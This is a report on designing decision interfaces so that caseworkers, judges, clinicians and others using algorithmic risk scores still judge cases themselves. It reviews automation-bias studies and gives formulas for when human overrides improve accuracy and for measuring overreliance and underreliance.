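# Designing decision interfaces so that people using algorithmic outputs still decide for themselves

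## What it means for a person to decide with a machine's output

Many hospitals, courts, banks and welfare offices use software that scores people, ranks them or recommends what to do about them, but leave the formal duty to decide with a person. That person, the *decision-maker*, sees the machine's output before it becomes final. Whether decision-makers judge each case or merely pass on the machine's answer depends on the screen, the controls and the workload. Psychologists and engineers first studied this problem in aircraft cockpits and industrial control rooms, long before present-day AI, and much of what they learned still applies.

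A caseworker in a child-protection office might receive a neighbour's phone report about a family. Software combines the family's records into a risk score, and her screen shows the word "high" above a button labelled "Confirm". She presses it, and an investigation opens in her name.

Three things would make this her decision. She needs information besides the score, such as the notes of the call or a conversation with the school, so that she has something to judge with. She must be able to disagree with the score, which requires enough time and a manager who will accept her disagreement, as well as a button for entering a different answer (laws on human oversight are also relevant here). And she must disagree when the case calls for it. One way to think about this last condition is to imagine changing the score from high to low while the family's file stays the same, and then changing the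 file, so that a hospital record now explains the child's bruises, while the score stays the same. If her decision always changes with the score and never with the file, the score alone is determining her decision. It is fine for the score to influence her somewhat, since it may contain information she lacks.

In this report, *mechanised judgement* means the failure in which a person's decisions follow the machine's output, or a fixed habit of accepting or dismissing it, regardless of what the case shows. Routine acceptance is the familiar form, but routine dismissal is easier to overlook because it resembles independence. Someone who has decided that the software is useless and closes every alert within seconds may be careful in other respects, but he has stopped judging whether each alert is right. Dismissal can also do harm. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita,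 2024) includes the US Navy's AEGIS combat system as a case of harmful bias against automation.

The caseworker's *unaided judgement* is the decision she makes, or would make, without seeing the score. An *override* is a final decision that departs from the machine's recommendation. *Overreliance* means following the machine when it is wrong, *underreliance* means rejecting it when it is right, and *appropriate reliance* means following it when it is right and departing from it when it is wrong. Psychologists use *mechanical prediction* to mean combining information by a fixed rule or formula instead of in a person's head. The risk score is a mechanical prediction, and possibly a very good one, while mechanised judgement is something that happens to the person who reads the score.

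The number of overrides does not show whether caseworkers are judging reports for themselves. Suppose the software is right about 90 reports in 100, the only choice is whether to investigate, and two caseworkers each override ten scores. The first overrides eight wrong scores and two right ones, and ends with 96 correct decisions. The second overrides every tenth score to show that he is paying attention. On average he corrects one wrong score and reverses nine right ones, and ends with 82 correct decisions.

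### How judgement drops out

*Automation bias* is using a machine's output in place of finding and weighing information oneself. It produces two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, the person acts on a wrong output. For example, the caseworker opens an investigation because of a high score, although the hospital record in the file explains the bruises. In an *error of omission*, the person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it, as when the score is low and the caseworker doesn't read a teacher's worried letter.

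Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, point out that a person shows automation bias only if they had access to evidence against the output. A caseworker who had no such evidence made a mistake but showed no bias. On the paper's account, an operator whose workload made checking impossible showed no bias either. The paper also excludes people who defer to protect themselves, and cites a survey of Canadian judges and lawyers, many of whom doubted the reliability of risk-assessment tools but preferred to use them because the tools lowered their own professional risk. These distinctions matter little to the family under investigation. Mechanised judgement is therefore the broader concept, and a designer who looks only for psychological bias will miss cases caused by a screen that shows too little or an employer who fears blame.

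When the causes are psychological, several processes usually operate at once. The first is *complacency*. In her early weeks the caseworker checks each score against the file. Checking takes ten minutes and hardly ever changes anything, so she does it less often, and she will not find out what she misses in the files she no longer checks. Kahn and colleagues quote a president of Tesla who tested the company's Autopilot in 2016 and admitted that he had driven past his exits because he was absorbed in emails and calls. In a related decline, *approval fatigue*, people look less carefully at what they approve as the requests multiply.

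*Anchoring* occurs within a single case, when the first figure a person sees pulls their later estimate towards it. A caseworker who has seen "high" reads the file for whatever would explain a high score. *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration* (Romeo and Conti, 2025) describes an experiment by Agudo and colleagues in which people assessed a defendant's guilt. Those who saw the AI's suggestion before forming a view were more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

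The remaining process is *loss of situation awareness*. Someone who handles a case from the start gradually learns who said what, what has changed and what does not fit. A person brought in at the end to approve the result lacks that knowledge and cannot acquire it in the half-minute before the next case.

### The early experiments

In 1992 Kathleen Mosier and colleagues simulated an engine fire for pilots and gave them an automated checklist that wrongly advised them to shut down the other engine. Jovchevski and colleagues report that 75 per cent of the pilots complied. With a traditional checklist, 25 per cent made the same mistake, so the automation accounts for a large part of the errors but not all of them.

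Mosier then worked with Linda Skitka and Mark Burdick on *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), which tested whether people would have missed these things even without automation. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) described the study as an experiment in which 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid. Skitka's final report to NASA, *Automation*, describes what appears to be the same experiment in detail.

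Each student kept a moving circle on target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft symbol passed a waypoint on a map, and watched a set of gauges for readings in the red. Over eight trials of a little more than eight minutes each, 100 events needed a response. For half the students, a monitoring aid announced the events and displayed what to do, but it displayed nothing for six events and a wrong instruction for six others. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges and the map were always accurate, so anyone who noticed a conflict knew to trust them over the aid.

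The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of the six events without a prompt, while the unaided students missed an average of 0.18. The aided students also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions. About 23 per cent of them followed all six, and one student followed none.

Aviation Today saw the gap between the groups as a reason for alarm about cockpit design. However, the students with the aid had higher total scores, which complicates that reading. The middle row of the table is the difference between the other two.

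| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 events on which the aid was right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 12 events on which the aid was silent or wrong | 5.64 | 11.83 |
| All 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The aid added eleven correct responses and lost about six. (The unaided group's 11.83 out of 12 looks too high beside its 82 per cent on ordinary events. Lenient scoring may explain some of it, since any response to an event without a prompt, right or wrong, counted as noticing it.) Whether the aid is worth using depends on what the twelve events are. It is if they are missed waypoints, but if they are engine fires, or children in danger whom the score has missed, a net gain of five correct responses in a hundred may not justify using it.

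The students who used the aid in Skitka's study made errors by following it, even though they underestimated its reliability. It alerted them to 94 per cent of the events, though sometimes with a wrong instruction, and they estimated on average that it had alerted them to about 81 per cent.

These participants were undergraduates who had done two practice trials and had nothing at stake, but professional pilots also made errors. Mosier, Skitka and Heers had pilots of aircraft with computerised displays fly simulated scenarios in which they could make both kinds of error. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and careful people may simply be more likely to report feeling accountable. Pilots also tended to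 "remember" cues that they expected but that had never appeared. If an organisation audits decisions by asking people for their reasons afterwards, an honest decision-maker may therefore cite evidence that was never on the screen.

### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which was mainly about industrial process plants, Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, had already explained why such results are to be expected. Designers who regard operators as slow and unreliable automate whatever they can. This leaves operators with the tasks the designers could not work out how to automate, an arbitrary collection that nobody chose to suit a person. Operators mostly watch that the machine works and take over when it does not.

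Bainbridge cites vigilance studies which found that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. An automatic alarm must therefore monitor the source, and someone then has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers sometimes try to force attention by making operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. People can likewise click a "Confirm" button without considering the machine's output.

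Taking over is no easier, because an operator who has only been monitoring and must act quickly has minimal information and skills that have faded from disuse. Manual operators used to come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Some operators would not accept the monitoring role. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where management had to be present at night to keep the staff from switching the process to manual.

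Bainbridge observes that a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, taking more factors into account and working faster, but then asks the operator to check those decisions. He cannot repeat the calculation in time, so he can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. But if human judgement was not good enough to make the decision, it is hard to see what standard he should apply. Bainbridge concludes that the operator has "an impossible task". If he must follow the decisions in detail, the computer has to reach them by methods and at a pace that he can follow, even where that is technically less efficient.

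The half-hour limit comes from watching for rare signals, so it may not apply to the caseworker, who reads one file after another. But divided or flagging attention does not fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found it among people with a single task, such as reading heart traces with computer support. The logical point applies to the caseworker in part. If she sees only the data that went into the score, she is in the operator's position, checking a machine that processes the same data faster than she can. But if she knows something the software does not, because she has spoken to the mother or knows that two records belong to different children, she has her own standard for checking the score.

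### Misplaced trust or a mental shortcut

Researchers largely agree on the errors. They disagree about the cause, and Jovchevski and colleagues sort them into two camps.

On the shortcut account, which Mosier and Skitka favoured, people use the machine's output to avoid the tiring work of searching for information and weighing it. They need not believe that the machine is superior. The students who underrated their aid and followed it anyway fit this account well. So do the 120 final-year medical students whom Lyell and colleagues tested on a simulated prescribing system in 2017. In simple scenarios, incorrect advice raised errors of commission by 65.8 per cent and errors of omission by 33.3 per cent compared with working without the system. One reason the researchers gave was that students looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistake.

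According to the trust account that Parasuraman and Manzey set out in 2010, people overestimate what the machine can do and may side with it even after looking at contrary evidence. Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) found this in a game about whether to cooperate with a stranger. Players first judged the stranger from a record of past choices. Among those who thought the stranger very likely to refuse cooperation, 6 per cent cooperated without advice and 44 per cent cooperated when advice labelled "AI" encouraged it. The same advice labelled as coming from a human expert had no significant effect. These players had already drawn a conclusion from the evidence, so saving effort explains little.

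Deferring to a better judge is sometimes rational, and Jovchevski and colleagues accept this for systems that reliably outperform people on tasks people cannot verify. To show that it isn't always rational, they describe a loan officer who thinks, without much confidence, that an applicant with an irregular income is probably creditworthy. The scoring system labels the applicant "high risk", and the officer follows the label because the system has served him well in general, even though he knows it learned from data with few such applicants. He is wrong to rely on the system's general reliability in this case.

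Rosbach and colleagues (2025) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts abandoned their own assessment for the AI's. Switching improved 29 estimates and made 38 correct ones wrong, so overall the results were slightly worse than if the experts had kept their first answers. The researchers did not control for the experts' confidence, so some of the switches may have been reasonable at the time.

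The two accounts are compatible, and Skitka's own work suggests when each applies. In an early study where all the relevant data were easy to see, believing that computers are superior strongly predicted who would follow a wrong recommendation. When information was harder to get, attention and effort mattered far more than belief. Which failure a designer will meet therefore seems to depend on how hard the output is to check.

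Taking a shortcut and deferring to the software need different remedies. If the caseworker confirms the output because opening the file takes six clicks and four minutes, the remedy is to make the file quicker to open, or to add *cognitive forcing*, a design step that makes people think before they can use the output, such as recording their own answer first. Neither helps much if she has read the file, reached the right view and then given it up. She needs to learn where the software fails, for instance which families its data cover badly. *Seeded errors* can help here. A tester who knows the right answers puts wrong outputs among test cases to see whether people catch them. An office can often tell from its logs which problem it has. Staff who never open the evidence are taking the shortcut, and staff who record a correct answer and then switch are deferring. Alberdi et al. (2009) warned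 that the word "over-reliance" hides such differences and leads organisations towards training and new procedures, which do not address all the causes.

### How well established the effect is

Romeo and Conti looked for experiments on AI tools rather than older computer aids. They reviewed 35 peer-reviewed studies from January 2015 to April 2025, eleven of them in healthcare. The studies had 19,774 participants, about 9,000 of them in one experiment on identifying aircraft. The usual measure was agreement with a wrong recommendation, and some effects were very large. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read mammograms with AI suggestions. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced radiologists and less steeply, from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent, among very experienced ones.

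Three of the 35 studies found no automation bias. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) asked participants in the Netherlands to decide on teachers' contracts, and the participants followed the algorithm selectively, when its advice matched a stereotype about teachers with Moroccan-sounding names. Selten and colleagues, studying police officers, and Bashkirova and Krpan, studying mental health diagnoses, also found that people accept advice that agrees with what they already think. Romeo and Conti reply that this cannot explain the radiologists in another study, who rated AI advice as poor and relied on it anyway. That seems right, but the three studies still deserve weight, because a decision-maker who accepts the output only when it suits her is acting on her own first impression, now with a machine's endorsement. A design that guards only against obedience to the machine does not address this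 problem.

Romeo and Conti state most of their review's weaknesses. The review leaves out conference papers, its search terms missed several relevant studies, and it does not pool the results into a single estimate. It supports the claim that the effect occurs across many fields, but gives little indication of how large the effect will be in a given office.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that automation bias persists with new AI tools and that its size appears to vary with the task, the interface and accountability. The report describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people worked on an annotation task with AI suggestions. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, as the shortcut account predicts, and when they viewed AI more favourably, as the trust account predicts.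 The evidence on accountability is thinner than the report's wording implies. Making Mosier's pilots accountable had no measurable effect, and in a personnel-selection study that Romeo and Conti review, warning people of possible errors made them check more, but stressing their responsibility did not.

Nearly all of these results come from experiments that people finish within hours. Bengio and colleagues note that there is little long-term evidence on how AI affects human autonomy, and that outside researchers seldom get data on real use. Researchers can still mostly only guess how a caseworker treats the score in her third year with the same software.

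## Settle what the person's judgement should add

An office that pays a caseworker to review each score presumably expects the review to prevent mistakes, and a designer should first find out whether it does. If the caseworker knows nothing relevant that the score leaves out, and weighs the facts no better than the software does, her review is unlikely to improve the decisions and may well make them worse.

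### Formulas against experts

In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl set out the classic comparison between a clinician and a formula that use the same facts about someone, such as test results, life history and an interviewer's ratings. The clinician thinks the facts over and perhaps discusses them with colleagues, while the formula produces a prediction mechanically. Four decades later, Grove and Meehl surveyed 136 studies comparing the accuracy of the two methods in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. They found that mechanical prediction was almost always at least as accurate as human judgement.

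*Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, a meta-analysis by Grove, Zald and colleagues, found that mechanical prediction was about 10 per cent more accurate on average, and substantially more accurate in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis. Pollock's *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* reproduces a count in which the human was more accurate in no more than 5 per cent. Many of the comparisons were therefore close to ties, but the formula is still the better choice in a tie if it is cheaper.

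These results are about combining information. People still have to gather much of it, and an interviewer's rating can go into the formula. The results don't show what happens when an expert sees the formula's answer and may overrule it, as the caseworker does. Economists have studied such overrides in courts and hiring.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examined 37,855 cases before 62 bail judges, who decide whether defendants go free until trial, in a large mid-Atlantic US city. The law there allows judges to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again, so the standard for a good decision is unusually clear. Software scored that risk and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 12 per cent of its recommendations to release and 54 per cent of those to detain, or 18 per cent overall.

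A lenient judge releases more risky defendants than a strict one, so it would be unfair to compare judges by how many of the people they released got into trouble. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the software at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 per cent of defendants, they asked how many would have missed court or been arrested had the software released the 80 per cent it scored as safest. Some of those people were in fact in jail, so nobody could observe what they would have done. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate the missing outcomes from similar defendants whom other judges had released.

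On average, the judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15 per cent. Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the software, and nearly 70 per cent made overrides that were no better than random. The weaker judges gave too much weight to facts that predict little, such as an out-of-state address. They also overreacted to vivid events. After hearing the case of a defendant who was arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, they detained more low-risk people, with no detectable effect on misconduct.

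Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2015), in *Discretion in Hiring*, found a similar pattern at 15 firms that recruit for simple service jobs, comparable to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated applicants green, yellow or red, but managers could still hire whom they liked. The firms had chronic turnover, and introducing the test lengthened the average stay by about a quarter. The researchers counted exceptions, such as hiring a yellow applicant while a green one in the same pool went without a job, as a share of the exceptions possible in that pool. Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher made hires who stayed about 6 per cent less time.

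The people these managers chose did not stay longer than those they passed over, as they should have if the managers had noticed something in the interview. The two groups can be compared because the same firm hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Green applicants hired this way stayed about 14 per cent longer than the red applicants hired ahead of them, and about 4 per cent longer than yellow ones, although the 4 per cent figure is too imprecise to rely on. Where the researchers had data on hourly output, they found no sign that managers were trading a shorter stay for faster work.

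The hiring evidence is weaker than the bail evidence. The data do not include job offers, so some apparent exceptions may be cases where the green applicants declined an offer. Hoffman and colleagues also compare managers who made many exceptions with managers who made few, so their results do not show that a firm would do best with none.

In both settings, people had little information to guide their judgement. The bail judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and the recruiters generally did not supervise the people they hired, so had few chances to discover their mistakes. I would not assume the same result for a caseworker who has spent an afternoon with the family.

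### The broken leg

Meehl himself gave the classic argument for letting a person intervene. Suppose a formula gives a probability of 0.9 that a professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then his doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the formula. Broken legs are too rare for the formula to include, but anyone who hears about this one knows the professor is unlikely to go.

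Caseworkers meet such cues too, for example when a hospital record explains the bruises or two records turn out to belong to different children. The argument justifies an override only when the cue is reliable, bears strongly on the outcome and lies outside the formula. An out-of-state address lies outside the bail software's formula, but it only weakly predicts whether a defendant will miss court or be arrested again. The weaker judges seem to have treated such ordinary facts as broken legs.

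The best tenth of the judges show that people can use this kind of information well. They outperformed the software, although they overrode it about as often as their colleagues did and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They differed in how they used information that the software lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to a defendant's mental health, drug use and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The two groups had similar years of experience, though the better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. A court could not keep these judges and restrict the rest, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate the size of the group but could not reliably identify its members.

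People can also catch errors caused by a malfunctioning tool. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, call workers decide which reports of child maltreatment to investigate. A tool introduced in August 2016 condenses hundreds of items from public records into a risk score from 1 to 20. A technical fault made some database queries wrongly return zeros, so workers saw some incorrect scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and found that workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when its score was wrong. This held even for the highest scored risks of removal from home, where workers needed a supervisor's approval to close the case.

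The workers had heard the call and could look at the records themselves, so they could judge the score independently. However, many of the wrong scores were close to the right ones, and a score counted as wrong only in the sense that it differed from what the model would have computed from correct inputs. The result is good evidence that people can notice the effects of faulty data, but it does not show that they predict better than a properly working model. People may also catch errors in only one direction. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study in which Maryland judges tended to discount sentencing recommendations that were mistakenly high but were more likely to go along with mistakenly low ones for violent offences.

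### Reasons other than accuracy

The Allegheny score estimates the chance of particular later events, such as the child's removal from home. The decision to investigate also depends on what the caller said, whether there has been a recent investigation and what resources are available. A worker who declines to investigate a high-scoring family because a colleague visited last week may agree with the score, so the office would be wrong to count her decision as a prediction error.

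Someone should also answer to the person affected by the decision. A parent can ask the caseworker why she opened an investigation, tell her that a record is mistaken and expect a reply. If this exchange takes place, it can justify a human decision even when that decision is no more accurate than the machine's. In the bail court, defendants appeared by video from jail in hearings that generally lasted less than five minutes, and judges typically asked them nothing. The defendants had almost no opportunity to influence the decision, even though a human made it.

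A broader argument is that statistics about populations cannot settle an individual case. Toma and Yusupov (2026), in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, accept that a model can estimate one patient's risk, but argue that it cannot provide the certainty a diagnosis often demands, and that clinical judgement must bridge the gap. But the clinician has no certainty either, and her judgement also rests on earlier patients. If 87 in 100 patients with certain findings have pneumonia, 87 per cent is the right estimate for the next such patient until someone learns something more about him. Without such information, known as a broken-leg cue, the appeal to the individual case gives no reason to expect a better decision.

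### Does the combination beat its parts?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023 that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It reports results as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by their standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The table breaks down this second comparison by type of task and by whether people or AI did better alone.

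| Experiments | Combination against the better of the two alone (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Choosing among fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creating open-ended content | +0.19 | −0.09 to +0.48 |
| Human better than AI | +0.46 | +0.28 to +0.66 |
| AI better than human | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

The gain for creative tasks could be due to chance, since its interval includes zero, but the difference between creative tasks and decisions was statistically significant. The last two rows matter most for a decision interface. One set of experiments in the review used the same design for different tasks, each with an AI that was 73 per cent accurate. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. In classifying images of birds, people scored 81 per cent alone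 and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. This hypothesis would also explain why oversight often fails where the machine is strongest.

If the law requires a person to decide, the office can only choose between a person with the machine and a person without it, so the relevant figure is the gain of 0.64. If the machine could decide alone, the loss of 0.23 becomes relevant. Both figures are averages across very different experiments, and neither predicts the result in a particular office.

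Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, updated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of them in the earlier set. Combinations of people and AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments and shrinks to −0.20 without the outliers. AI agents found and selected the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work, so the exact values are provisional. Still, newer AI does not seem to have removed the problem.

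The loss can have causes other than automation bias. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, Playford, Brescacin and colleagues (2026) tested five cardiologists on detecting a dangerous narrowing of a heart valve. Each read 200 heart ultrasounds twice, once with an AI's result and once without, with a four-week break between rounds. The AI flagged all 100 severe cases, 18 of the 50 moderate cases, and none of the 50 with mild or no narrowing.

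The cardiologists detected 79.4 per cent of the severe cases without the AI and 83.8 per cent with it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of their errors were in cases where the pressure difference across the valve is low, which makes the narrowing look less serious. Detection of these cases rose only from 66.4 to 71.7 per cent, so the cardiologists missed more than a quarter of them even with the correct answer in front of them. But with the AI they read about 24 per cent faster and made better decisions about whom to refer for further tests.

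The researchers suspect entrenched reporting habits, and one experienced cardiologist was no more accurate with the AI than without it. The improvement was significant when that reader was excluded, but dropping someone after seeing the results is weak evidence. The AI's perfect score also deserves some caution, because the study defined severe narrowing by ultrasound measurements and the AI works from such measurements too. The team also developed the software, and some of the researchers are at Echo IQ. Even so, the readers' errors are a clear case of underreliance.

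### The break-even rule

For a yes/no decision, simple arithmetic shows when overrides help. Let *p* be the probability that the machine is right. Let *f* be the share of its right answers that the person wrongly overrides, and *h* the share of its wrong answers that the person rightly overrides. The final decision is right in two situations. Either the machine was right and the person left its answer alone, which has probability *p*(1 − *f*), or the machine was wrong and the person reversed it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*h*. Therefore:

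final accuracy = *p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*

Suppose the machine is right 90 per cent of the time, and the caseworker overrides 5 per cent of its right answers and corrects 40 per cent of its wrong ones. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.40 = 0.895, slightly below the machine alone. In 1,000 cases she corrects 40 errors and introduces 45. She introduces more errors than she corrects, even though she rarely overrides a right answer, because the machine gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones.

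Her review improves accuracy only if (1 − *p*)*h* is greater than *pf*, which means that more than half of her overrides must be right. The break-even value of *f* is *h*(1 − *p*)/*p*. In the example, this is 0.40 × 0.10 / 0.90, or about 0.044. This value falls quickly as the machine becomes more accurate.

| Machine's accuracy | Break-even *f* if the person catches 40% of errors | Break-even *f* if the person catches 80% of errors |
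|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10.0% | 20.0% |
| 90% | 4.4% | 8.9% |
| 95% | 2.1% | 4.2% |
| 99% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The severe cases in the cardiology study are the limiting case because the AI was right about all of them, and every override was therefore an error. Participants using the AI detected 83.8 per cent of these cases, so *f* was about 16 per cent.

The rule treats all errors as equally bad. If *B* is the benefit of correcting a wrong answer and *C* is the harm of spoiling a right one, the review is worthwhile when (1 − *p*)*hB* is greater than *pfC*. With the caseworker's figures, *B* must be at least 1.125 times *C*. If she mostly catches children in danger whom the score missed, and her own mistakes mostly lead to unnecessary visits, her review may be worth having although it lowers accuracy. If she mostly prevents unnecessary visits, and her mistakes mostly leave children in danger, her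 review is worse than the accuracy figure suggests. A full account would also subtract the value of her time.

### Choosing among four arrangements

An office can leave the full decision to a person, with the machine's output as one piece of information at most. This suits cases where people are more accurate than the machine, as with the bird images, or where the decision depends on aims the score does not measure. It also suits decisions where the person affected should be able to argue with whoever decides, as long as the decision-maker has time to listen.

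Alternatively, people can supply input to a rule. The caseworker rates what she heard on the call and saw in the home, and a formula combines her ratings with the records. This uses people to gather information and prevents them from giving a striking detail too much weight. It might have helped in the bail court, where officers noted aggravating factors that predicted misconduct but that the software ignored and the weaker judges underweighted. But a fixed rule can't account for an unforeseen fact, such as a broken leg, so the office needs some way to handle exceptions.

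Under selective review, the machine's answer stands in most cases and a person examines the rest. Suppose that in the example above the office can pick out 100 of the 1,000 cases in which the machine is right only 70 per cent of the time. If the caseworker reviews just these, with the same *f* and *h*, she corrects 12 errors and introduces 3.5. Accuracy rises to about 90.9 per cent, compared with 90 for the machine alone and 89.5 when she reviews everything. The hard part is finding those cases. Toma and Yusupov suggest auxiliary software that flags patients who differ markedly from those in the training data, and in Allegheny a check for implausible zeros might have caught the faulty scores. They also warn that automating routine cases leaves clinicians with only the hardest ones, on which the caseworker's *f* and *h* may well be worse than the example assumes. (How to divide a single case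 into stages is a separate question.)

Finally, the office can reasonably do without individual review when the machine is more accurate than its reviewers, the reviewers have no useful information of their own, and nobody affected needs a personal hearing before the decision takes effect. People would still choose the rule, set its threshold, check samples of its decisions and hear complaints. If the law requires individual review, or the public would not accept decisions made without it, the office should give the reviewer information or a task that makes her review worthwhile, since a signature alone adds nothing to the decision.

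## Set the measures and the test before designing

Once an office knows what its reviewers should add, it should decide how to check whether they add it before anyone designs the interface, because people can defend almost any design once it exists. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) make a similar point about audits in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, arguing that an organisation can justify any form of oversight in hindsight as the best possible one.

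Langer and colleagues contrast two kinds of test. An auditor with a checklist checks whether there is a stop button and whether someone has warned the reviewers about automation bias. An experimenter gives the reviewers wrong outputs and counts how many they catch. The checklist is cheap, but an office could tick every item while its caseworkers confirm every output. The experiment costs more, needs people who know how to run one, and may need repeating when the software or the staff change. Langer and colleagues suggest experimenting where a checklist gives no clear result, and a checklist can hardly show whether people exercise judgement.

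### Why acceptance proves little

The share of outputs that reviewers accept is the easiest figure to collect, but like a count of overrides, it does not show whether they rejected the right ones. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) calculate in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that a person who accepts seven out of ten answers from a machine that is right 70 per cent of the time may get anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent of her decisions right.

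Final accuracy can mislead as well. Suppose a machine is right 80 per cent of the time and a reviewer cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones. If she accepts 70 per cent of the machine's answers at random, 62 per cent of her decisions will be right. If a new screen leads her to accept 90 per cent, that figure will rise to 74 per cent. The screen's designer may report a gain of twelve points, although the reviewer's judgement has not improved.

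Questionnaires do not replace measuring what people do. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people's stated reliance on an AI correlated only moderately with how often they followed its advice (r = 0.425), accounting for about 18 per cent of the variation in how often they did so.

### Two hundred cases

Suppose the caseworker judges 200 reports, and the testers know the correct yes/no answer for each. She records her own answer, sees the machine's, and then makes her final decision.

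| First answers | Cases | What she does | Finally right | Finally wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 120 | Keeps her answer | 120 | 0 |
| Only the machine right | 40 | Switches on 30 | 30 | 10 |
| Only the caseworker right | 20 | Keeps her answer on 8 | 8 | 12 |
| Both wrong | 20 | Keeps her answer | 0 | 20 |
| All | 200 | | 158 | 42 |

She is right in 140 cases (70 per cent) on her own, and the machine is right in 160 (80 per cent). Her final decisions are right in 158 cases (79 per cent) and agree with the machine in 182 (91 per cent). With the same machine accuracy and the same rate of agreement, her final accuracy could have been anywhere between 71 and 89 per cent, depending on which 18 of the machine's answers she rejected.

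Two rates describe her errors better:

overreliance rate = wrong outputs followed / all wrong outputs = 32/40 = 80%

underreliance rate = right outputs rejected / all right outputs = 10/160 = 6.25%

She corrects eight of the machine's errors and introduces ten of her own, so she falls just short of the break-even point.

The overreliance rate of 80 per cent includes 20 cases that she would have got wrong anyway. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object to counting these, because the machine did not talk her out of anything. They leave out every case in which person and machine start with the same answer, and calculate two ratios from the rest:

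relative AI reliance = switches to a right output / cases where only the machine was right = 30/40 = 75%

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept / cases where only the person was right = 8/20 = 40%

By this count, she accepted the machine's wrong output in 60 per cent of the cases where it could have misled her. Researchers have not agreed which count to use. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that ten took the first approach, ten took Schemmer's and two took another. Anyone comparing published figures therefore has to check whether they include cases where both the person and the machine were wrong. A designer can use both counts, since the 80 per cent measures how often a wrong output reaches a family and the 60 per cent measures how often one replaces a sound judgement. The 20 shared errors call for better information,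 because a bolder caseworker would still have had no reason to object.

Schemmer's ratios require people to answer once before they see the output, and 20 of the 22 experiments collected such an answer. Schoeffer and colleagues caution that many real jobs have no such step and that people may cling to the answer they have just given. Recording a first answer is also a form of cognitive forcing, so a test that includes it may overstate how well people will decide with a screen that omits it. For such a screen, the office can measure unaided accuracy on separate cases and use the overreliance and underreliance rates, which require only the output, the final decision and the correct answer.

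When the answer is a number, researchers often use the *weight of advice*:

weight of advice = (final − initial) / (advice − initial)

If the caseworker puts the risk at 30 per cent, the machine's estimate is 70 and she settles on 60, the weight is 30/40, or 0.75. A weight of zero means she ignored the advice, and a weight of one means she adopted it. The weight is undefined when the two first estimates are equal, and it can be extreme when they are nearly equal. An average can also hide what people do, because a mean of 0.5 could come from someone who always goes halfway or from someone who fully adopts the advice in half the cases and ignores it in the rest. The weight also doesn't show whether moving was wise, so testers should calculate it separately for advice that was closer to the truth than her first estimate and advice that was further away.

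### Telling right outputs from wrong ones

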